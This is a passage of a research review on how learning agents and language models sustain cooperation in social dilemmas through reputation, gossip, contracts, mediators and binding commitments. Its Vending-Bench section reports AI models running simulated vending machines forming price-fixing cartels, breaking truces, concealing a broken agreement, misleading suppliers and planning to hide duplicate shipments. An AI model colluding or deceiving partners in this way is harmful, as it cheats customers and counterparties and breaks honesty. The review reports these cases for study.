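People and agents both cleaned more, and collected more apples, when players were identifiable. For the agents, this follows closely from the design, because the researchers built in a concern for reputation and then corrupted the information it depended on. Both people and agents also organised the work by taking turns, which is more informative because the reward did not require it. They could have divided the river into territories instead. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn, since apples become scarce soon after a cleaner leaves the river.

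The results of this experiment support the idea that people care how others see them. But players could not refuse to help a free-rider or choose a different group, so the experiment didn't test whether losing partners deters free-riding. The agents' concern for reputation is also a disposition, much like guilt or envy.

### Ostracism needs a cooperator to begin with

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents disconnect from each other. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for ten steps per episode. At each step, both got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each agent used one network to choose whether to cooperate and another to choose whether to stay connected. If either agent disconnected, both got 0 for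 that step.

When both agents learned from scratch, they did not learn to cooperate, even if they could disconnect at every step. The researchers then made one agent always cooperate. Without the option to disconnect, its partner learned to exploit it. With the option available at every step, the cooperator learned to connect 63% of the time after its partner cooperated and 40% of the time after its partner defected. Cooperation fell during training but then recovered. When the agents could disconnect only at every other step, the cooperator learned to avoid its partner most of the time, whatever the partner did, and cooperation collapsed.

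Ueshima and colleagues also programmed one agent to disconnect from defectors but let it learn whether to cooperate. Both agents learned to defect, and a defector that earns 0 from another defector loses nothing when the connection breaks. Like peer punishment, ostracism can protect cooperation more easily than start it. Among Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, choosing partners by reputation also failed to start cooperation when punishment was unprofitable.

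The experiment had only two agents, so an abandoned cooperator could not look for a better partner, and there was no third agent to pass on a warning. Partner choice and warnings are both important to the case for reputation.

### Gossip among language models

Language-model agents already have a concept of reputation, so they may avoid some of the Q-learners' difficulties. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called RepuNet, tested mainly with 20 GPT-4o mini agents. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks others see it. It can also gossip, and it decides whether to keep the partner for future rounds.

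The researchers tested a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows average cooperation at the end of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
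| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept reputations, perhaps because it rarely warned about free-riders. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive. Reputations had a large effect, though they have had a much smaller effect on current models in direct comparisons with other arrangements. RepuNet also has each agent reflect on its own reputation, which may remind it to behave well. The researchers did not test this reflection separately from the agents' judgements of others.

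In RepuNet, agents can meet the same partner again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a donation game in which no pair meets twice. After each encounter, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to severe criticism.

They first worked out when self-interested agents could cooperate. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agents can't cooperate, for the same reason that peer punishment unravels. They also can't if the game has no fixed end but only the two parties to each interaction see what happened. With public gossip, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least c/b. A donor who refuses saves c now but loses b the next time it needs help, so b × γ must be at least c. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

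The experiments used eight models and told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
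| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Without gossip, the four reasoning models and two of the chat models never cooperated. When the agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives and are not simply less cooperative. This may help explain the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found, since agents in their game could not build a reputation.

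However, the runs were too short to provide much evidence about whether cooperation would last. The image scores in the results show that each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

### False records and honest disagreement

Gossip can be wrong, and mistakes weaken the incentive to help. Suppose that donors have a record for the recipient with probability q, and that a record is wrong with probability e, so that it shows a helper as a free-rider or the reverse. The condition for helping to pay becomes

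q × (1 − 2e) > c/b.

With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and records for half of all recipients, an error rate of 10% gives 0.4, which is above the cost-to-benefit ratio of one third. An error rate of 20% gives 0.3, which is below that ratio, so agents again do better by free-riding.

Agents can also disagree without anyone lying. Suppose A thinks C is bad, B thinks C is good, and both use stern judging. When A refuses to help C, B concludes that A is bad. If B later refuses A, those who shared A's opinion of C will think B is bad. A single difference of opinion can spread this way until the group no longer agrees on whom to help. Image scoring avoids this problem because observers need to see only what the donor did, so the rules that repair image scoring are more vulnerable to disagreement.

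One remedy is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, agents help anyone whose score is above a threshold, so one mistaken judgement is less likely to make a good partner look bad. Forgiveness is less promising. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* finds that occasionally labelling bad agents as good adds to the confusion and lets defectors spread. Occasionally helping agents who are labelled bad is useful in a few cases, but does not bring full cooperation.

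Language is another remedy, because a message can explain why a donor refused. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation fell sharply, as it had among the Q-learners. Even after the researchers explained the signals, some models still did worse than with full messages.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less help to agents that kept refusing to help, so they still earned more than these two. But sending a message did not reduce an agent's payoff in this game. If reporting a free-rider takes effort or provokes revenge, agents may leave it to others, and the second-order free-rider problem returns.

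### New names for old free-riders

A reputation record doesn't deter free-riding if its owner can discard it. If helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3, a free-rider that takes a new name after every refusal to help receives 3 each time, while an honest helper earns 2. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online markets, where people can easily get a new pseudonym. They found that members must then treat newcomers with suspicion until they have earned trust, which disadvantages honest newcomers.

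Charging for names is an alternative. In this example, a fee of more than 1 makes a new name for every refusal unprofitable, while an honest agent pays only once. But a fee high enough to deter free-riders may also keep out poor newcomers, and it does less to stop an owner from using many names at once to praise one another. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues had only two colluding agents, which is a mild test because one owner can run hundreds of copies of a program.

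Friedman and Resnick also considered names that a person can obtain only once, from an intermediary that everyone trusts. This would stop both kinds of abuse, but the group would again depend on a shared authority, at least to keep the register of names.

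## The view that agents need binding agreements

A bad reputation hurts a free-rider only later, and only if future partners hear about it. An agreement the parties cannot break works immediately, even between strangers who will never meet again.

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for binding agreements in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). Suppose a factory saves 30 a year by dumping waste in a river, and the waste costs a fishery downstream 50. If the factory has the right to dump, the fishery can pay it 40 to stop, which leaves both better off by 10. If the fishery has the right to clean water, the factory would have to offer at least 50 for permission to dump, which is more than the 30 it would save. The river stays clean in both cases, and the legal right only affects who pays.

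The same reasoning applies to social dilemmas, because free-riding harms the others more than it benefits the free-rider. The agents could therefore agree to stop free-riding in exchange for payments that leave everyone better off. They must be able to bargain cheaply and commit themselves to what they agree, but they don't need to like each other or have a record of past conduct. Coase thought real bargaining was often too expensive, but programs can exchange and check offers much faster than people can.

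### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before they play, they sign a contract under which a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5. The table shows one player's payoff.

| The other player | Cooperate, no contract | Defect, no contract | Cooperate, with contract | Defect, with contract |
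|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating if there is no contract, but the contract makes cooperating yield 0.5 more than defecting. Any transfer above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, because the transfer must exceed both T − R (greed) and P − S (fear) in the earlier notation, and both are 1 here.

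Both players then cooperate and get 2 each, so nobody ever pays the 1.5. To make cooperation the better choice when the other player cooperates, an outside sponsor who could only offer rewards would have to pay each player more than 1 every time they cooperated.

Each player also has a reason to sign. If refusing means there is no contract, a player who refuses can expect 1 instead of 2.

### Why the best outcome follows in theory

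*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended this idea from single choices to games of many steps, such as Cleanup and Harvest. Before the game begins, one agent proposes a contract from a given set, and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the contract moves rewards between the agents during play, based on their actions. If anyone rejects it, the agents play the original game.

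By their theorem, the agents maximize the group's total reward in every equilibrium of this enlarged game that does not rest on empty threats. The theorem assumes that all agents can observe the full state of the game, that the set of contracts is rich enough, and that the transfers always happen as written.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the result holds. Player B can get a payoff of 1 without a contract, so it will accept any contract that gives it more than 1. Player A proposes the contract and can keep the rest of the total payoff. A therefore wants the total to be as large as possible, which happens when both cooperate.

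A could propose the following terms:

- If both cooperate, B pays A 0.9.
- If only B defects, B pays A 2.5.
- If only A defects, A pays B 1.5.

If A cooperates, B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If A defects, B gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for B in both cases, and the same is true for A. So they both cooperate, which leaves A with 2.9 and B with 1.1.

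The theorem therefore guarantees a large total payoff but not a fair division of it. A gains 1.9 from the contract and B gains 0.1, only because A had the right to make the offer. A could have kept almost the entire gain by offering B slightly less.

The result also assumes that agents can work out how everyone will behave under each contract. Learning agents have to find this out by trial and error.

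### Teaching agents to use contracts

A reinforcement-learning agent that is offered a contract at the start of training can't tell whether it is a good one. The contract's value depends on how the agents will behave under it, and they have not yet learned to play. An agent may therefore learn to reject contracts before it has seen what they could achieve.

The training method that Christoffersen and his co-authors developed separates learning to play under a contract from learning to negotiate one. In the first phase, the program imposes a randomly chosen contract on each game, and the agents see its terms while they learn to play. They learn, for example, how much cleaning is worthwhile when the others pay a lot for it and when they pay nothing. In the second phase, the agents use what they have learned about play to learn which contracts to propose and accept.

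In Cleanup, a contract can make the other agents give some of their reward to whoever removes waste from the river. In Harvest, it can take reward from an agent that picks an apple where few other apples remain. The researchers also tested contracts in single-move games and in a traffic problem where cars can let an ambulance through. Agents with contracts generally achieved higher total rewards than selfish agents that learned without them.

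These results are good evidence that selfish learners can use contracts once they have them, but weaker evidence that they would invent contracts themselves. The researchers had already decided that the Cleanup contract should pay for cleaning, so the agents only had to settle the amount.

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) show that a richer set of contracts also leads to higher welfare under partial observability, where agents can't see everything. But a richer set gives learners more to explore, so a designer has to balance how good the best contract is against how easily the agents can find it.

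Another program can search for a contract that helps the agents cooperate. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests a design, updates its estimates and picks the next design for the information it should provide. The method treats feasibility as a goal alongside performance, to avoid wasting its search on contracts that look good but can't work. In the social dilemmas tested, it found feasible contracts that significantly improved coordination and the group's reward.

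### Agreeing on actions

Agents can also agree on what each will do, without payments. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues tested this with reinforcement-learning agents in games where one player's gain was always another's loss. Two players could do better by forming an alliance, but each was tempted to let the other do the work. Ordinary learners failed to form alliances.

The researchers then let every agent propose a deal at each step. Each proposal named a partner, the action the agent wanted from that partner, and the action it would take in return. If two agents' proposals matched, the game made them carry out the actions. With these contracts, the agents learned to form alliances.

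This kind of agreement makes cheating impossible, but specifying it takes a lot of work. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that agents would need to decide what to accept for every combination of actions in every state. If writing a contract takes resources, the agents would also spend those resources at every step.

A player can instead give up an option on its own, for example by making itself unable to defect. The computer scientists Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer call this disarmament and designed a procedure for players to disarm in turn. Willis, Du and colleagues note that disarmament improves the expected results but can't resolve every social dilemma.

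### How much reward must agents share?

Willis, Du and colleagues propose a simpler contract, which agents sign once before the game. Each agent promises the others fixed shares of whatever it earns. The contract doesn't mention actions, so it doesn't have to define cooperation. The researchers define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still having a reason to do what is best for the group.

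In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. If the other cooperates, cooperating still earns 2, because the two transfers cancel out. A lone defector keeps only 3 × s, and the exploited cooperator has nothing to share with it. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

2 ≥ 3 × s,

or s ≤ 2/3. The case in which the other player defects gives the same limit. Each player has to share at least a third of its reward, and slightly more if cooperation is to be strictly better.

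The public goods game is harder. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who gives a token loses 0.6, while each of the others gains 0.4. If everyone divides what they share equally among the other three, the player's own income changes by

−0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 − s.

Each player can keep at most 40% of its reward. In general, the limit is the multiplier divided by the number of players, so with 100 players and the same multiplier, each could keep at most 1.6%.

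Large groups don't always need so much sharing. Suppose n players stand in a circle, and each can pay 1 to give the next player 3. If everyone shares equally with the whole group, helping pays only if each player keeps at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 60% for three players but only 2.9% for a hundred. If each player shares only with the neighbour who can help it and keeps a fraction s, helping pays as long as 3 × (1 − s) ≥ s, so everyone can keep 75% however large the circle is. Willis, Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in games they built from networks of players. They also provide an algorithm that finds the smallest transfers that work for a given game.

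These calculations leave out the drawbacks of sharing rewards. An agent that keeps 1.6% of its income and depends on 99 others for the rest gains little from working harder when nobody else benefits. It is also exposed to their bad luck and mistakes. And the contract requires someone to verify each agent's earnings, which rival companies may prefer to hide.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

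A mediator is a third party that players may let decide for them, according to a plan known in advance. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz published a general theory of mediators in 2009. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect on that player's behalf if only one does. The table shows what a player gets.

| The other player | Hand over the decision | Defect oneself | Cooperate oneself |
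|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the decision | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Letting a mediator decide is never worse for a player than choosing for itself, and it is better if the other player also uses the mediator. The arrangement involves no payments, and the mediator can't punish a player who ignores it. It only needs to control the actions of the players who use it.

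With more players, the plan must cover the case where someone stays out. In the public goods game, a mediator that contributes everyone's tokens only if all four players use it discourages staying out, because a player who does so gets 20 instead of 32. But one stubborn or faulty player then ends cooperation for everyone. A mediator that needs only three players would prevent this, and those three would get 24 each. The fourth would get 44, so each player would prefer to be the one who stays out.

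In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dmitry Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents instead of writing its plan by hand. The mediator learned to maximise the group's total reward, subject to constraints that gave agents a reason to use it. Without such constraints, a mediator that maximises only the total might sacrifice one agent for the rest, and that agent would do better acting for itself. The experiments were a demonstration in small games and don't show how well mediators would learn in larger ones.

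### When players write their own promises

The contracts described so far take effect only when every party has accepted all the terms. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that binding promises made separately by each player are not always enough for cooperation, even when everyone keeps them.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. A player who defects alone gets 4 − 2.1 = 1.9, so cooperating is better. Cooperating is also better if the other player defects, since it brings −1 + 2.1 = 1.1 instead of 0.

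But player A can do better with a different promise. A announces that it will pay B 5 if A cooperates, and 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. The payment of 5 makes A worse off cooperating than defecting, even with the 2.1 it would receive from B. B therefore knows that A will defect. Given that, B gets 0.1 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends with 2.9 instead of 2.

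B could use the same trick, so the two generous promises are not an equilibrium. The power to commit creates a new dilemma one stage earlier. The trick works if T + S is greater than R + P. In the milder game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sums are equal, and A would get only 1.9 by trying the trick.

Ivan Geffner, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a fix in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025). Players commit to payments in small, capped steps, and each further step requires everyone's consent, so a player who sees another start to exploit the process can stop it early. Starting from an equilibrium of the original game that meets a technical condition, the procedure can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that makes every player better off than in that equilibrium.

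### Staying out of the contract

A contract also needs enough signers. Suppose the four players in the public goods game consider a contract that makes its signers give all 20 tokens. Those who don't sign keep their tokens.

| Players who sign | Payoff of each signer | Payoff of each non-signer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

If three players have signed, the fourth does better by staying out. The three still prefer their contract to none, because they each get 24 instead of 20. Two players alone would lose by signing. So the likely result is a contract among three players, while the fourth stays out and gets more than they do.

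A clause that cancels the contract unless all four sign can solve this problem only if a holdout doesn't expect the other three to sign a new contract without it. The holdout would get only 20 if there were no new contract, but the other three would gain by signing one. The theorem on formal contracts includes this clause and avoids the difficulty by allowing only one offer.

The Anh Han and colleagues have studied how commitment could spread in populations whose members copy successful behaviour. In their 2013 model of the prisoner's dilemma, some players pay a small cost to arrange an agreement before they play. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay compensation. The model also includes players who accept agreements in bad faith and others who keep agreements but never pay to arrange one.

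With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose that arranging an agreement reduces payoffs by a total of 0.2, split equally between two players who both want one. Each then gets 1.9 for cooperating. A player who accepts in bad faith gets 3 minus the compensation, so compensation above 1.1 is enough to deter bad faith.

Players who wait for others to arrange the agreement are second-order free-riders, and compensation doesn't affect them because they never break an agreement. They get 2 from a partner who pays for the agreement. But when two of them meet, neither proposes an agreement and both defect, so each gets 1. In this example, the two types do equally well when about 89% of the population pays for agreements. Free-riding on the cost of commitment is therefore self-limiting, unlike free-riding on contributions in a public goods game.

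In 2015, Han and colleagues compared two ways committed players can respond to those who refuse to join a public good. They can cancel the project or give up some of their own payoff to restrict the outsiders' share of its benefits. Restriction worked better, especially in large groups. In 2022, Han found that an institution should reward joining as well as punish broken commitments. The signers in the table also need a way to get others to join, because a fine for breaking the contract doesn't affect a player who never signs.

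### Who gets the gain?

An agent with the sole right to make offers can take nearly all the gain from an agreement. People often refuse such offers even when refusing costs them money, so a contract that a selfish agent would accept may fail with people.

Economists have proposed the Coco value as a fair starting point for negotiation between two players. Each player gets half of the highest total they could earn together. The player in the stronger position also gets a payment equal to half the lead it could secure if both players cared only about beating each other. Neither player has such an advantage in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so each gets 2. In an unequal game, the stronger player gets more, which makes that player easier to persuade to sign but preserves some of the inequality.

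Another approach is to have a third party write the contract. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) study a principal that sets the contract terms for the agents. They gave the principal a concern for fairness and let it learn simple contracts of the same form for every agent. These contracts equalised the agents' outcomes in a sequential social dilemma without reducing efficiency. The agents could remain selfish because the principal was concerned with fairness, so the approach depends on someone ensuring that the principal has this concern.

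### What the contract does not cover

A contract can cover only conduct the parties can foresee, describe and check. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in some situations that matter. An agent may do exactly what such a contract rewards and still harm the group.

For example, in the version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, agents achieve nothing if they remove both types equally. A contract that gave the same reward for any piece of waste removed would still reward them for doing this. The parties could add a clause about which type to clean, but they would have to discover the problem first.

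Sharing rewards avoids some of these gaps, since an agent that finds a new way to harm the others also reduces its own reward. The parties need to share less when their contract targets harmful acts more precisely, but no contract both requires little sharing and covers every unforeseen act.

Every contract also needs an enforcer. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the simulation transfers the rewards automatically, and no agent can block the transfer. Outside a simulation, the parties might use a court, or each leave a deposit with someone they both trust. A program on a blockchain can also hold the deposits and release them according to fixed rules. However, it can act only on the information it receives, so someone must report whether a household cleared its part of a canal, and both parties must trust the report.

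Contracts need the same kind of shared authority to enforce them that defenders of sanctions want. That authority has a narrower task under contracts, because the parties write the rules and it only has to apply them.

### Contracts between language models

Language models can read and write contracts in ordinary language, so a designer doesn't have to list the possible terms in advance. Julian Yocum and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), with language-model agents that played Minecraft. They added a way for the agents to make contracts and a way to judge whether the agents had kept them. Contracts improved the results, though the researchers described the experiments as preliminary. Ordinary language leaves more room for dispute than a formula does, so the judge has more power.

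Agreements can also take the form of code. In 2004, Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even in a single round and without payments. The players need only be sure that the game will run the programs as submitted.

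*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, tested language models in such games. The models wrote some cooperative programs and some deceptive ones. Reading a partner's code is of little use to an agent that misunderstands it. More recent comparisons have found contracts and mediators especially effective with capable language models.

### Agreements without an enforcer

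Many agreements have nobody to enforce them. The board game Diplomacy is a good test of such agreements because its seven players negotiate alliances, then choose their moves secretly and are free to break any promise. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind had reinforcement-learning agents agree on limits to each other's next moves.

Agents that negotiated did better than agents that could not, as long as everyone kept the agreements. But agents that broke agreements took advantage of the honest ones. The most successful of these predicted what their partners would do if the partners kept their word, and chose the best response.

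Some honest agents stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken an agreement. Others also tried to make it do worse for the rest of the game, which was more effective. An agent that learned when to break its word against these punishers kept more than 99.7% of its agreements, but it still gained a slight advantage by breaking a few late in the game, when the others had little chance to retaliate. Punishing also left the punishers somewhat worse off, so they had a reason to stop. Relying on unenforced agreements therefore raises the same difficulties as peer punishment.

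Recent language models have made and broken less desirable agreements. The company Andon Labs tests them in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which each model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to earn as much as possible. The models compete for customers because their machines stand next to each other, and they can email each other.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which AI models paid $1.50 for each drink they sold. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. The management answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

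Each model had a strong incentive to undercut its rivals. At $2.15, each sale made a profit of 65 cents, and a model that charged a cent less still made 64 cents. If three machines were sharing the customers equally and one took them all this way, its profit on that drink would almost triple.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are counts, not rates, so a model that made more agreements had more to break. The Japanese site TechFeed describes one case in which Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices.

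Opus 5 also found a partial substitute for an enforcer. It began selling goods to its competitors at a bulk discount, on condition that they followed its retail prices. Opus 5 could withdraw the discount from a competitor that broke this agreement, so it didn't need the management to punish that competitor.

An enforcer would have made the price agreements last, but at the expense of customers, who weren't party to them and gained when the models broke them. Coase's argument covers only harm to people who take part in the bargain. Two firms that bind themselves to high prices solve their own dilemma by making others worse off, as the allied agents did in the games where one player's gain was another's loss. Many countries prohibit price-fixing agreements for this reason, and courts do not enforce them. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate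 the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements.

None of the three newer models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

The newer models were still not reliable partners in legitimate trade. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw, while Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

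## How the arrangements compare when the same agents use each

The experiments described so far can't show which arrangement works best, because most tested a single arrangement with agents built for it. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues needed a public record of sanctions, while those of Christoffersen and colleagues had learned to play under contracts. Neither set of agents could use the other's rules without new training, and it isn't clear whether retrained agents would still count as the same agents. If one set cooperates more, the reason may be the rules, the training or the game.

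A language model can read the rules of any arrangement, so researchers can test the same agents under different rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

### Four games and six sets of agents

They used four small games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as in the contract example: 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- The public goods game has three players, who each keep or pay in 1 point, and a multiplier of 1.5.
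- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less. Both do well by naming 5, but naming 4 against a 5 earns 6, and the same temptation leads down to 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the trustee shares, and 4 if neither does. A trustee who keeps the proceeds of a full investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

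The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning. Each combination of game, arrangement and models ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and had an 80% chance of playing another round. Under reputation, partners changed at random every round. The basic version of reputation showed agents what their partner had recently done. The extended version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, and so on.

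For mediators and contracts, the agents had to write the terms themselves. Each agent proposed one design, and then all agents voted for as many as they liked. The design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator design listed the action to take for each possible number of users. A contract set one amount for each action, which anyone taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them, and it applied only if everyone signed.

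### What theory predicts

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can support cooperation. With mediators, contracts, repetition or extended reputation, players can reach any outcome that they all prefer to some equilibrium of the original game, such as universal defection. They can do so in a new equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats. Repetition and reputation also require further rounds to be likely enough. For basic reputation, and whenever agents see only a limited history, the proof gives a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players might not want to carry out their threats.

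The proof adapts the harshest form of retaliation from repeated games to each arrangement. For example, with mediators, all players propose the same mediator design and refuse to use any other.

The experiments met the conditions on further rounds, though only narrowly in the trust game. A trustee who keeps the proceeds gains 10 immediately, then loses 6 in each round of retaliation. Over three such rounds, the expected loss is (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) × 6 = 11.7, so sharing is still better.

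However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so it can't predict which arrangement will work best.

### Do current models defect when nothing is added?

In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, but in only about 20% of those in the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had linked free-riding to reasoning, but Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected in these games.

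Current models do cooperate in some social dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds with an announced end. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single rounds, but in these longer games Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated at least 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

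The Gemini 3 models all defected in the final round, when retaliation was no longer possible, which fits the results of Tewolde and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56% of the time, which suggests that some models are disposed to cooperate. But the newest Claude models played each combination only once, and only against programs with fixed strategies.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between studies. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own total points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal. The story around a game may also matter. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing the same payoffs as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, though this estimate is rough because it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

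Telling agents to maximise their points is a hard test of cooperative dispositions but a suitable test of institutions, which should work even when agents are selfish. Agents given this instruction can still come to cooperate in other ways. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a nearly identical instruction, and finds that telling agents how similar they are to the other player can lead them to cooperate.

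### How much each arrangement recovered

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation each arrangement recovered when all six sets of agents were equally common. 0% means agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for individual games are calculated from the payoffs they report.

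| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Basic reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

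Contracts had the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than both. Each combination was run three times, so differences of a few points in a single game mean little. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reputation did poorly than that contracts are better than mediators.

Repetition did worst in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. It did best in the trust game, where the trustee in theory has the least reason to cooperate. The models' choices therefore did not closely follow the strength of the incentives.

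Even so, self-interest was the main reason the agents gave for their choices. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into fifteen types, and the most common reasons for cooperating were to raise their own payoff and to seek an equilibrium. Agents almost never mentioned fairness or social norms.

### When better-earning models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then asked what would happen if users switched to the models that earned more. They used replicator dynamics, a standard procedure in evolutionary game theory. All the models start with equal shares of a simulated population. At each step, a model's new share is proportional to

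old share × e^(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population).

A model that earns 1 point more than another therefore gains about 10.5% on it at each step, and the researchers ran 1,000 steps.

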